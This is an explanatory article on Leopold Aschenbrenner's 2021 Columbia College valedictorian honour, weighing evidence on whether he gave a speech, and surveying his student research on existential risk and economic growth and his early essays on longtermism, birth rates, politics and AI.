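# Leopold Aschenbrenner as Columbia College Valedictorian in 2021: The Address and His Early Writing

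## What is known about the 2021 valedictory address

Leopold Aschenbrenner was the 2021 valedictorian of Columbia College, an undergraduate school of Columbia University in New York. At many American colleges, the valedictorian, who receives the graduating class's top academic honour, also gives a farewell speech. No text, recording or press report of such a speech by Aschenbrenner is known. In the recent years for which accounts of the College's graduation ceremony exist, other people gave the speeches, so he probably did not give one.

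In spring 2021 Aschenbrenner was 19 and finishing a degree in economics and mathematics-statistics. He had co-founded Columbia's effective altruism group and researched long-run economic growth. Three years later he became widely known for "Situational Awareness", a series of essays on the approach of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He later also became widely known for a hedge fund of the same name.

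Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They therefore give great weight to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Aschenbrenner wrote about these ideas in 2020 and 2021. That writing is poor evidence of what the missing speech said, because he wrote it for readers who went looking for it and might have told an audience of classmates and their parents something different.

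Columbia's students have two graduation ceremonies. At University Commencement, the president confers degrees on students from all the schools together, and each school also holds its own Class Day for its students. Columbia News (2021) described the school ceremonies as the occasions for awards and invited speakers, so a valedictory address would most naturally belong at Class Day. At Commencement in 2020, the deans of the schools gave the speeches before the president conferred the degrees (Columbia College, 2020). In 2021, the College's Class Day was on 28 April and Commencement was on 30 April, both online.

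### How the College chooses its valedictorian

Each graduating class at the College has a valedictorian and a salutatorian, the second-highest honour. Columbia College's *Academic Awards, Honors and Prizes* describes them as the two seniors "most distinguished in their overall academic achievements". Faculty members nominate candidates to a Committee on Honors, Awards, and Prizes. The criteria are a high grade average, the strength, breadth, depth and rigour of the student's work, and evidence of intellectual promise, character and achievement outside the classroom. That page lists the 2018 winners, and Columbia College's *Meet the College’s 2025 Valedictorian and Salutatorian* (2025) uses nearly the same words, so the committee very likely applied the same criteria to Aschenbrenner's class.

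According to *Valedictorian*, an entry in WikiCU, a wiki about Columbia, the committee first identifies no more than 15 students with grade averages above 4.00, which is possible because an A+ counts for more than an A. It then asks those students' major departments for evaluations and uses them to pick the winners. The wiki's editors suspected that the arithmetic favours the natural sciences, where top students can earn A+ grades that professors in "softer" disciplines rarely award. They pointed out that Rabi Scholars, a group of high-achieving science students, were valedictorian five times between 2002 and 2007.

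None of these criteria include skill at public speaking. The College has a separate award for that, the George William Curtis Prize, for students who excel at delivering orations in English.

### Whether the College's valedictorians give speeches

Accounts conflict on whether the Columbia College valedictorian speaks at Class Day. According to WikiCU, the valedictorian "gets to deliver a speech at Class Day". But Maxim Pinkovskiy, the 2008 valedictorian, told the campus news site Bwog that "the valedictorian of Columbia College does not give a speech on Class Day". Some students had asked him to write one anyway, so a few weeks after graduation he wrote an address around three sayings of Confucius, which Bwog published.

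Pinkovskiy is a better source than the wiki entry because he was in a position to know whether the College had given him a slot. The entry is a general statement by unnamed editors, and it lists him as a valedictorian. Under his text on Bwog, an anonymous member of the class of 2008 wrote that a committee picks the salutatorian partly for the ability to write a speech. Another complained about the speech that the class "actually had to sit through". Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but these fit what happened in later years.

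When Peter Sterne covered Columbia College's 2011 Class Day for Bwog, he went through the speakers in order and did not mention a valedictorian. The salutatorian, Elizabeth Lyon, spoke first, about Plato's *Meno* and the value of struggling with questions that have no final answer. The keynote speaker, the dean, the university's president, the head of the senior gift fund and the class president followed.

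Bwog (2014) interviewed that year's two winners soon after the College announced them. The salutatorian, Samuel Walker, said he was "a little bit nervous about the speech". The valedictorian, Margarete Diaz Cuadros, said she was shy and a little uncomfortable with the attention, but she did not mention a speech. Given her shyness, she probably would have mentioned one if she had to give it.

By 2024, the College had a student speaker separate from the valedictorian. Columbia College's *Graduating Lions Take the Field at Baker for Class Day* reports that the valedictorian, Kathy Fang, and the salutatorian were among the students who came on stage for awards. It lists the featured speakers as the dean, the journalist Poppy Harlow, the class president and a student speaker, Nicolas Lama. The 2025 valedictorian also received an award from a dean (Columbia College, 2025), as did the 2026 valedictorian,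 Joseph Karaganis (Columbia College, 2026). In 2026, Columbia College again listed a student other than the valedictorian as the student speaker.

Under its 2026 rules, Columbia College chose its student speaker separately from its valedictorian. Any graduating student in good academic and disciplinary standing could apply by submitting a draft of 500 to 750 words, a résumé and a recording of themselves reading the draft. A committee of College staff then picked three semi-finalists, had them refine and present their remarks over several weeks, and chose one. A valedictorian could enter, but grades beyond good standing were not among the criteria, and the faculty committee that awards the academic honours had no part in the selection.

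The College has had at least two arrangements since 2008. In the earlier one the salutatorian spoke, and in the later one the winner of an open competition speaks. It is unclear when the College switched, and 2021 falls between the 2014 interview and the 2024 ceremony, so either arrangement could have applied that year. Neither entitled the valedictorian to speak, so Aschenbrenner would have needed to win a competition, if there was one that year, or to benefit from an exception.

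The wiki's claim may come from a memory of an older custom. According to WikiCU's *Class Day*, the College's valedictorian and salutatorian spoke in 1941, and the only other speakers were the university's president and the dean. In 1961 the valedictorian John Vaio gave Columbia's first Latin valedictory in sixty years, while his classmates followed along in English translation. The custom lapsed sometime between Vaio and Pinkovskiy. The same entry gives a more qualified account of current practice, in which the student speakers are usually class presidents and either valedictorians or salutatorians, "depending on the school".

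### The online ceremonies of April 2021

Custom is a less reliable guide to 2021 because the year was unusual. The College told students on 25 February that the pandemic would keep Class Day online, according to the next day's issue of Columbia College's *Take Five Minutes for College Updates* (2021), an internal staff newsletter. Organisers who have to adapt a ceremony for the screen can easily change who speaks. The 9 April issue said there would be "numerous opportunities for seniors to include their own voices", as well as virtual toasts and gatherings on campus to watch the broadcast.

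The nearest precedent is the first online Class Day, in May 2020. Columbia College described a broadcast of messages and photographs from graduates and their families, with remarks by the dean, the keynote speaker and the class president, but did not mention the valedictorian. If the College followed the same plan in 2021, Aschenbrenner could have appeared on screen for a few seconds, as any of his classmates could, without giving a valedictory address.

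The fullest account of the 2021 ceremony is a short feature in the alumni magazine, Columbia College Today (2021), with an excerpt from the dean's speech a page earlier. Neither piece mentions a speech by a student. The dean, James Valentini, spoke about "beginner's mind", a Zen Buddhist idea of looking at the world as if for the first time, and told the graduates that everyone is a beginner in an unprecedented year. The keynote speaker, the actor and director Mario Van Peebles, urged them to think critically, widen their circle of friends and not be afraid of "good trouble".

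That omission may not mean much. The feature also leaves out the class president, though class presidents spoke in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. The magazine had two pages to fill, mostly with photographs, and may have kept to the two best-known names.

A list of the year's speakers across the university has the same limitation. *Here's Every Columbia Class Day Speaker We Know (So Far)* (Moffitt, 2021) lists only Van Peebles for the College. But it also lists only the keynote speakers for the engineering school and the School of General Studies, which teaches mostly older and returning students, although both schools had plans for their valedictorians.

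Jesse Adams (2021), in *Meet Columbia Engineering's 2021 Valedictorian and Salutatorian*, wrote on 19 April that the engineering school's valedictorian, Noah Huber-Feely, would receive a medal and speak at Class Day ten days later. Columbia Engineering (2021) reported afterwards that viewers heard from him, the class president and a graduate student. The Columbia School of General Studies included its valedictorian, Christopher Thompson, in *2021 Class Day Speakers Announced* (2021), which announced the featured speakers for its own ceremony on 28 April.

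These cases show that valedictorians could still give speeches when ceremonies were online. They are weaker evidence about the College, because practice varies among Columbia's schools and the College had done things differently for years. They also suggest one way a mistaken memory could arise, since someone who recalls a Columbia valedictorian speaking online in the last week of April 2021 may be remembering a real speech by someone other than Aschenbrenner.

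A dozen web searches found no text, recording or report of an address by Aschenbrenner. The searches did not cover video sites, where the College's broadcast may survive; the archive of his blog, where he could have posted a written address like the one Pinkovskiy gave to Bwog; or the transcript of University Commencement that Columbia University (2021) published. A recording or printed programme of the College's Class Day would settle whether he gave a speech. Until one is found, the case that he did not rests on the College's fairly consistent practice before and after 2021.

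### The honour and the speech in later accounts

Columbia College announced Aschenbrenner as its 2021 valedictorian, along with the salutatorian, on 9 April, nineteen days before Class Day. The announcement confirms that he received the title, but it cannot show that he spoke at the ceremony, which had not yet taken place. Biographical accounts still rely on it for his part in founding the effective altruism group and for his research work at Columbia and Oxford.

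Later accounts of Aschenbrenner's career repeat the title, usually alongside his age, because graduating first in the class at 19 is a striking way to begin the story of a young man who later worked at OpenAI and ran a large fund. Readers who know that American valedictorians customarily give a speech will assume he gave one. Retellings also tend to call him valedictorian of Columbia University instead of Columbia College. The university had no single valedictorian that spring. Aschenbrenner, Huber-Feely and Thompson each held the title at their own school, and only Huber-Feely's school reported on a speech by its valedictorian after the event.

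## Does economic growth make human extinction more likely?

Aschenbrenner's main research project as a student was about whether economic growth makes human extinction more likely. He concluded that faster growth may raise the danger for a long time, possibly centuries, but improves humanity's long-run chances of survival. This conclusion depends on two assumptions that critics have doubted: that societies spend much more on safety as they get richer, and that much of the danger comes from the time humanity spends at a risky stage of technology.

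Aschenbrenner set out the argument as a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), nineteen months before the College named him valedictorian. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, mentored him. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, issued the next version, *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In October 2020 he retold the argument for general readers in "Securing posterity", an article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. On his own website he called the article *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*.

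### From new dangers to safety spending

The argument starts from the dangers of technology. Nuclear weapons exist, advances in biotechnology might let someone engineer a pathogen that kills everyone, and some people fear that artificial intelligence could go rogue. Technological progress also drives economic growth, so it can seem that people who care about future generations should want growth to stop.

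But people's priorities change as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less and less to an already comfortable life and they have more to lose by dying. In his 2019 simulation, Aschenbrenner valued a year of life at four times a year's consumption, for example $80,000 for someone who consumes $20,000. With the preferences he assumed, doubling consumption to $40,000 would raise the value of a year of life to about $260,000, or six and a half times consumption.

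People who value survival that highly will give up more consumption to protect it, so workers and scientists move into safety work. Danger rises while a society is rich enough to build dangerous things but not rich enough to care much about preventing a catastrophe. It falls once safety efforts outgrow the new threats. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner called his version the "existential risk Kuznets curve". He equated the dangerous middle of the curve with what the astronomer Carl Sagan had called the "time of perils".

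If growth stopped in that middle stage, the risk would stay at the same level. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a common benchmark in this literature, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Growth leads people to spend heavily on safety sooner. In a passage of the article that appears in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Aschenbrenner argued that the total risk therefore falls, even if the risk in the near future rises.

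### The formula for the hazard rate

In the 2019 model, people produce either consumption goods or safety goods. Safety goods include pollution control, arms treaties and laboratory protection. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

- δ is the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall level.
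- C is the economy's total consumption, and H is its total output of safety goods.
- ε is the strength of consumption's effect on risk: 1% more consumption raises the hazard by about ε%.
- β is the strength of safety's effect: 1% more safety lowers the hazard by about β%.

Aschenbrenner's simulation used 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β. With these values, the hazard rises by about 7% if consumption and safety both double. To keep the hazard steady while consumption doubles, safety has to grow to about two and a half times its original level.

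The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over the whole future. If the hazard rate settles at any constant level above zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite.

Whether growth makes extinction more likely depends on ε and β, on whether the share of resources spent on safety can change, and on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and survival comes to matter more than further consumption.

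| Strength of the two effects | Hazard if the safety share is fixed | Hazard if the share adjusts and γ is below 1 | Hazard if the share adjusts and γ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| ε equal to β | Settles above zero | Settles above zero | Falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Rises without limit | Settles above zero | Falls to zero |
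| ε far above β | Rises without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

"Far above" here means that (ε − β)/β is greater than αλ/(1 − φ). The right-hand side is the growth in income per head that research eventually produces for each 1% of population growth, where α is the effect of ideas on output, λ is the gain from adding researchers, and φ is how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Above this threshold, danger grows with the economy faster than safety research can reduce it, even if nearly everyone works on safety.

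Aschenbrenner had little data to show which row describes the real world. Most estimates put γ above 1. He could not find good figures for safety spending, but he reasoned that both the danger and the share of effort going into safety had risen over the past century, which in his formula means that ε is larger than β. He also thought the last row was "surprisingly possible", but set it aside, partly because nothing anyone did would matter in such a world. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to do, but it means his hopeful result assumes that the problem is solvable. The abstract of the 2019 draft ended with a warning that catastrophe might be impossible to avert, but the 2020 abstract omitted it.

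With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year today, the simulation gave humanity a 19.3% chance of long-run survival. Doubling population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, from 1% to 2% for 30 years raised the chance to 20.8%. But a boom followed by an equal slowdown lowered the chance by 0.17 percentage points, because it temporarily raised risk without leaving anyone richer. Aschenbrenner chose the inputs to show the shape of the curve, so the 1.5-point gain is not an estimate of the real effect of faster growth.

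Much of the model comes from the work of Chad Jones, a Stanford economist. Aschenbrenner's website features a post called "My Favorite Chad Jones Papers", which describes them as some of the "most beautiful" theory on long-run growth. The model's economy is based on Jones's 1995 growth model, in which researchers produce ideas and population growth sustains economic growth. Robert Hall and Jones showed in 2007 why richer people put a higher relative value on staying alive, and in 2016 Jones showed how a society might accept slower consumption growth for the sake of safety. Aschenbrenner replaced the individual risk of death in Jones's work with a shared risk of losing civilisation, and he let consumption raise that risk. He also made the risk depend on the total size of the economy rather than its size per person, because the climate responds to total emissions and a nuclear winter would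 depend on the total number of weapons.

### Whether societies buy enough safety

In the model, a single planner chooses the best level of safety spending for people who care more about the present than the future. No such planner exists, and protection from extinction is a global public good. Each country bears the full cost of its own safety spending but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the spending to others.

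Aschenbrenner acknowledged this and warned against treating the curve as a prediction for any particular country. He defended the planner as a rough guide to what institutions would aim for over the very long run, and as a limit on what even perfect institutions could get from an impatient public. He argued that growth loosens that limit. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises concern for safety about as much as halving people's impatience, from 2% a year to 1%. Making people richer could then partly substitute for persuading them to care about the far future. This is a good reason to study the ideal case, but it isn't evidence that real governments come close to it.

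Carl Shulman, who has written on the costs and benefits of preventing catastrophes, made a sharper objection in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented the draft. He argued that states spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or falling behind, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union built their largest nuclear arsenals when they were richer than ever. If rivalry causes most of the danger, agreements between rivals would reduce it more than higher incomes would.

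*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this objection. In its model, firms in a large enough market race to build AGI even though they see the danger and expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

Timing is another problem. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI talk about the next 20 to 100. At 2% annual growth, income doubles in about 35 years. If the worst danger comes within a few decades, people will not be much richer by then unless AI itself speeds up growth.

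According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but questioned its link between risk and consumption. He thought that new technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks, so a richer society's willingness to consume less might do little to reduce them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and said that it withstands Thorstad's criticism. Their new formula is δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The exponent α now measures how strongly technology directly raises risk, and β now measures how strongly risk falls when society holds consumption back, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection.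 Survival is possible only if β is larger than α and γ is above 1. The first condition means that a society can always become safer by using all its new wealth for protection. With the values in their simulation, doubling technology while keeping consumption the same halves the hazard. Thorstad's doubt therefore becomes a doubt about whether β is larger than α, which no one has measured.

They also conceded more about politics than the 2020 article had, writing that slowing technology can lower total risk if policy fails badly enough and for long enough. They cited work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that present policy is far from ideal. They added that their result is not an argument against regulation, because growth makes people safer in the model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

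*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which Alex Holness-Tofts and a co-author wrote with Trammell's input, concludes that some common objections to the original paper are weak but others are strong. It advises readers not to change their views much because of the original paper. That seems right for the 2019 model, which shows that growth could make humanity safer but offers little evidence that it will.

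### Whether danger comes from time or from new inventions

The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose humanity has to make 20 inventions to get through a dangerous stage, and can do it in either 20 years or 10.

| Source of danger | Chance of surviving if it takes 20 years | Chance of surviving if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 82% | 90% |
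| 1% for each invention | 82% | 82% |
| 1% for each invention, or 1.5% if rushed | 82% | 74% |

If danger builds up over time, as it does with a standing arsenal of nuclear weapons, faster growth reduces the total risk, and permanent stagnation eventually leads to extinction. If each invention carries its own risk, the rate of growth doesn't change the total risk, but stopping permanently after ten inventions leaves a 90% chance of survival. If people make more mistakes when they rush, faster growth increases the risk.

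Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from being at a given level of technology "state risk" and the danger from introducing new technology "transition risk". If state risk is the only danger, speeding up all technology together never lowers the chance of long-run survival. In their simulation that chance is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

For transition risk, they added a term for the pace of technological development, raised to a power ζ. Doubling the pace halves the time each stage takes but multiplies the risk per year by 2^ζ. Without safety policy, going faster therefore reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1.

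They found that faster development can be safer under a good safety policy, because it prompts stricter precautions. Once a society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). But the result assumes that one precaution can protect against many experiments. They pointed out that this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

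If all the danger is transition risk, stopping completely is the safest course, which is the opposite of the advice in the 2020 article. Jones has reached more cautious conclusions about AI with models of this kind. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter piece that favours the Trammell version, he thinks even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, though AI that lengthened human lives could justify accepting more risk.

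The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), considers the two kinds of danger together and concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Trammell and Aschenbrenner no longer claim that faster growth is generally safer, only that there is a safest rate and that it is usually above zero. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

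2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, concludes that when danger exists, only speed reduces exposure to it. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for faster growth to increase transition risk, if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Humanity could already be above the safest speed, for which the abstract gives no figure.

The case against stagnation also concerns only whether humanity survives in the very long run. Commenters on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the article, asked whether it would still make sense to speed up growth if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose stopping growth today would fix the risk at 0.01% a year, while continuing means a 50% chance of catastrophe this century and near-perfect safety afterwards. Stopping gives better odds of survival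 for almost 7,000 years, after which continuing gives better odds. A longtermist would therefore continue, while someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren would stop.

Most of these results also assume that dangerous and protective technologies speed up or slow down together. If protection instead improves on a fixed schedule, as in an example Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave, speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero.

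Proposals to slow AI development usually aim to hold back dangerous capabilities while safety research continues. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, with a delay of at most a year. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. One version of the delay cuts it to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements and on an assumed minimum for the productivity of safety research, and nobody knows the true minimum. Waiting adds months of exposure to existing AI models, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, but in Gan's model, what the company learns during the delay more than makes up for this. A general economic slowdown would not have that effect in the 2019 model,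 because it would hold back safety research too.

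## What he wrote and said about posterity, ambition and politics

Apart from his growth research, Aschenbrenner mostly wrote and spoke in 2020 and 2021 about what could make a rich society stagnate, such as comfort, conformity and falling birth rates. He also looked for a reason to care about distant descendants that does not depend on how many of them there will be. He said little about AI, and his expectations for it were far more modest than those that later made him famous.

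### The interview with Ben Yeoh

Aschenbrenner posted a long podcast interview on his blog on 23 June 2021, less than two months after graduation. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh* (2021), Yeoh, a London podcaster, passed on a question from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted to know whether it is efficient to be a valedictorian. Cowen had liked the growth paper so much that he invited Aschenbrenner to a conference in Washington on the day it took place, and gave him a grant because everyone else there had one.

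Aschenbrenner answered, "Probably not." He thought he had studied past the point where it was worthwhile, and that he would have learned more from research, blogging or reading on his own. Coming top also suggested to him that he needed stronger classmates. But he said that while rising from fourth to third in the class gains a student almost nothing, rising to first brings a title that may help for years. He called the title an award and did not mention a speech.

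Aschenbrenner wanted elite universities to be smaller, and imagined Columbia at a tenth of its size, admitting only its most promising applicants. Yeoh objected that the best students may raise the level of everyone around them. Aschenbrenner replied that inventors capture only about 2% of the social value of their research, so everyone gains when talented people achieve more. That figure shows that invention is valuable, but his only evidence that separating the best students produces more of it was the companies that have come out of Harvard.

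He contrasted this ideal with Germany, where he grew up. Germans, he said, "hate anyone that deviates from the norm", which he gave as his reason for leaving. They consider separate schooling for gifted children unfair, and they have no equivalent of Oxford or Cambridge, which he thought left the country without competent leaders. Most of his evidence was personal experience. The one dataset he cited, by the Columbia economist Miguel Urquiola, dates the decline of German universities to the early twentieth century, well before the postwar culture he was describing. Urquiola's explanation, as Aschenbrenner recounted it, was more about competition among American universities than attitudes to talent.

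### Cowen's 700 years

Aschenbrenner also argued that Cowen's views on growth and extinction are inconsistent. Cowen favours rapid growth because its benefits compound, but expects civilisation to last only about another 700 years. In Aschenbrenner's telling, Cowen thinks weapons will keep getting cheaper until a nuclear bomb costs around $10,000 and someone deranged enough uses one. If so, faster growth would bring the end closer, and slower growth might give humanity 1,500 years instead of 700.

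This point is stronger than he made it sound. If civilisation ends when technology reaches a certain level, halving the growth rate doubles the years people spend at every level of income before then. Rapid growth remains appealing only if some of the danger comes from the passing of time, or if safety technology can remove the threat. Aschenbrenner hoped that safety technology could, and suggested radiation monitors on every street corner. He admitted that the world might be as fragile as Cowen believed, but set that case aside, as he had in his paper.

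He was also less sure of his own paper than he had sounded in 2020. He told Yeoh that the main danger might be transition risk, such as that from the arrival of AI, and that politics might fail to keep up with a faster economy. He still leaned slightly towards the paper's conclusion, but said he wouldn't be surprised "if it went either way".

### Falling birth rates

He worried more about growth stopping altogether, which he thought falling birth rates could cause. In the growth models he favoured, each new idea is harder to find than the last, so steady progress needs ever more researchers, and a shrinking population can't supply them. Chad Jones, the economist whose work he had built on, calls the result an "Empty Planet".

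Aschenbrenner suggested giving parents $50,000 as they leave the delivery room, because children grow up to have ideas that benefit everyone, but he doubted that money would be enough. He thought that people who have children purely for their own enjoyment may be content with one, and he wondered whether only a religious revival could change that. He admired the Mormons, who believe that families stay together after death.

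Aschenbrenner feared that low birth rates would become permanent, partly because people from small families tend to want small families. But the same tendency should eventually reverse the decline. If a tenth of couples have three children, the rest average 1.3, and all children grow up to follow their parents' example, the population falls to about 58% of its original size after three generations. By then most people come from the larger families, so the population starts growing again. He knew of this argument and cited the rising share of Orthodox Jewish children in Israel's schools, but he distrusted such forecasts because Mormon birth rates had fallen too. A permanent decline therefore requires people to copy the society around them more than their own parents, which may well happen, but he gave no evidence for it.

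### A longtermism based on inheritance

Much of what he told Yeoh still depended on counting future lives. He said most of the future's expected value lies in the possibility that humanity survives for millions of years. While explaining his doubts about vegetarianism, he described himself as "almost to an extent too total utilitarian". Total utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so they count an extra life worth living as a gain. A month later he proposed a different basis for longtermism.

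Dave Karpf sets out the counting argument in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*. On this argument, future people matter as much as people alive today, and there will be trillions upon trillions of them if humanity spreads through the cosmos, so their interests far outweigh ours. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives on average. By this reasoning, that is better than saving one million people for certain today.

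In *Burkean Longtermism*, posted on 26 July 2021, Aschenbrenner started instead from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who criticised the French Revolution. Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and wrote that "people will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors". On this view, people inherit a civilisation and have a duty to pass it on to their children and grandchildren. Aschenbrenner's example was his great-grandmother, who was born in 1934, saw the firebombing of Dresden and waited a decade for her father to return from a Siberian prison camp.

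Someone who respects inheritance gives long-lasting habits and institutions the benefit of the doubt and distrusts bold plans for steering the far future. Aschenbrenner imagined that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have concluded that the best plan was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He preferred to support things that have done good for a long time, such as economic growth, and to guard against old dangers such as war, plague and tyranny. He also wanted societies to keep the means of correcting their mistakes, including the freedom of religious groups to live differently from everyone else.

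An advantage of this argument is that someone can want to prevent extinction without accepting that trillions of possible people outweigh everyone alive, because extinction would break the chain of inheritance however many people might have lived. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, likewise suggest that some political values might support longtermism independently. But a duty to pass on a civilisation gives little guidance on how much the living should sacrifice for it, which the counting argument is at least an attempt to work out.

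Burke's sentence also makes a psychological claim, that people who think about their ancestors do more for their descendants. A great-grandmother's stories may explain why Aschenbrenner cares about posterity, but they don't show that the claim is true of people in general.

His reliance on the test of time is the weakest part of his argument. Sustained growth is recent, and he noted in the same essay that stagnation has arguably been the historical norm. Experience is also least useful for judging new dangers. A society can learn from a bad law or a lost war, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Aschenbrenner treated pandemics and weapons of mass destruction as modern forms of ancient threats, but their ability to kill everyone would be new.

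He conceded that his position might be "just … conservatism" and suggested, more modestly, that longtermists had mostly drawn on progressive instincts and should take conservative ones seriously too. These objections do not refute that more modest claim. The essay seems to have attracted little discussion, though *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023) quotes it approvingly as a suggestion for how longtermism could improve.

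### Television, Europe and trade with China

The essays he had written the previous winter show the same dislike of comfort and uniformity. In *Against Netflix* (2020), he complained that talented people waste their most creative hours on television. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had said that he wrote a book without taking time off work by watching almost no television for six months. At Columbia, Aschenbrenner had seen students binge late into the night and have no energy for anything else the next day. Social disapproval helps limit drinking and drug use, so he called for a temperance movement against television. Yeoh objected that people had made similar complaints about newspapers, and Aschenbrenner replied that Netflix is addictive and that people handle addiction badly. But one writer's experience is weak evidence of what most viewers would do with a free evening, and many would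 probably find another way to relax.

In *Europe's Political Stupor* (2020), he argued that European countries had suppressed real political conflict after the Second World War and now followed American politics as a substitute. As a result, he wrote, ideas from the American left spread across the West, leaving democracies with fewer alternatives to learn from. He blamed this uniformity for the West's slow response to Covid, which several Asian countries had contained by ignoring Western advice. He acknowledged the best objection, that dull politics may be necessary for peace on a continent that fought two world wars. He answered that Europe has changed, and that voters who never get a real choice may turn to an authoritarian who promises them one. He cited the Brexit vote and the rise of the far right in Germany as early signs, but didn't show that a lack of choice had caused them.

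*The Economics of Decoupling* (2021) is more technical. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to fight a long war without Chinese imports, and argued that a general tariff mostly reduces imports the country could easily do without. If a tariff raised prices by 10%, imports of toys might fall by 30%, while imports of a vital mineral might fall by only 1%. He proposed cutting imports of every product by the same percentage, perhaps 5%, and auctioning licences to import the rest. High licence prices would show which products the country can't easily replace, including obscure components that no government board would think to check.

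But the effects of a small cut may poorly predict those of a complete one, because buyers will give up their least important uses first. Mayer, Méjean and Thoening, in *United States: The Security Paradox of Trade Decoupling from China*, also warn that reducing dependence could strengthen America's bargaining position but contribute to a costly escalation. Later events support his diagnosis better than his remedy. A speaker in the Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* said that the Trump administration backed down after its 2025 tariffs because China controlled critical supplies.

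### How his views on AI changed

None of those three essays discusses AI, though "Burkean Longtermism" mentions it as a preoccupation of other longtermists. Aschenbrenner found it ironic that people who care about the next billion years end up working on short-term problems such as "making sure AI goes well".

He told Yeoh that society as a whole underrated AI but that effective altruists probably overrated it. He thought a language model with human-level ability could plausibly arrive within five to ten years and would help with work such as drafting reports. It might change the world as much as the internet had, but he did not expect economic growth to jump to 20% a year. He stressed that he was very uncertain, and for that reason he still ranked AI among the top things to worry about.

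His blog, For Our Posterity, has no posts between July 2021 and 29 March 2023, when he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He used "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators tell them. He wrote that developers relied on people to judge a model's answers, and that this would stop working once models produced plans too complicated for people to check. He had believed "a couple of years ago" that plenty of people were working on the problem, but now estimated that there were about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%, and thought that a billion-dollar effort by the best researchers could solve alignment.

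One commenter on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* at the forum LessWrong accused Aschenbrenner of caricaturing existing research and doubted that money and talent from mainstream machine learning would be enough. Aschenbrenner's low estimate of the field's size doesn't answer that criticism, because a problem can be both neglected and very hard.

A week later, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), he wrote that AI would be "at the very least" as important as the internet, which had been his central guess in 2021. He now saw a large chance of something more like the industrial revolution, with 100 million AI researchers available to every research project. That would remove much of the economic reason for worrying about birth rates, since growth would no longer depend on a growing number of human researchers. He acknowledged that he had "updated in the last few years too".

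He went further in "Situational Awareness" in 2024, forecasting AGI by about 2027 and systems far more intelligent than people roughly a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

He expressed a fear of authoritarian China in both his early and later writing. In "Burkean Longtermism" he wrote that totalitarianism had twice nearly enveloped the world in the previous century, and he repeated this almost word for word in his reply to Cowen. In 2021 he worried about war and supply chains, but by 2024 he saw AI as the deciding factor, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of that year's series, that the free world's survival would depend on the race to AGI.

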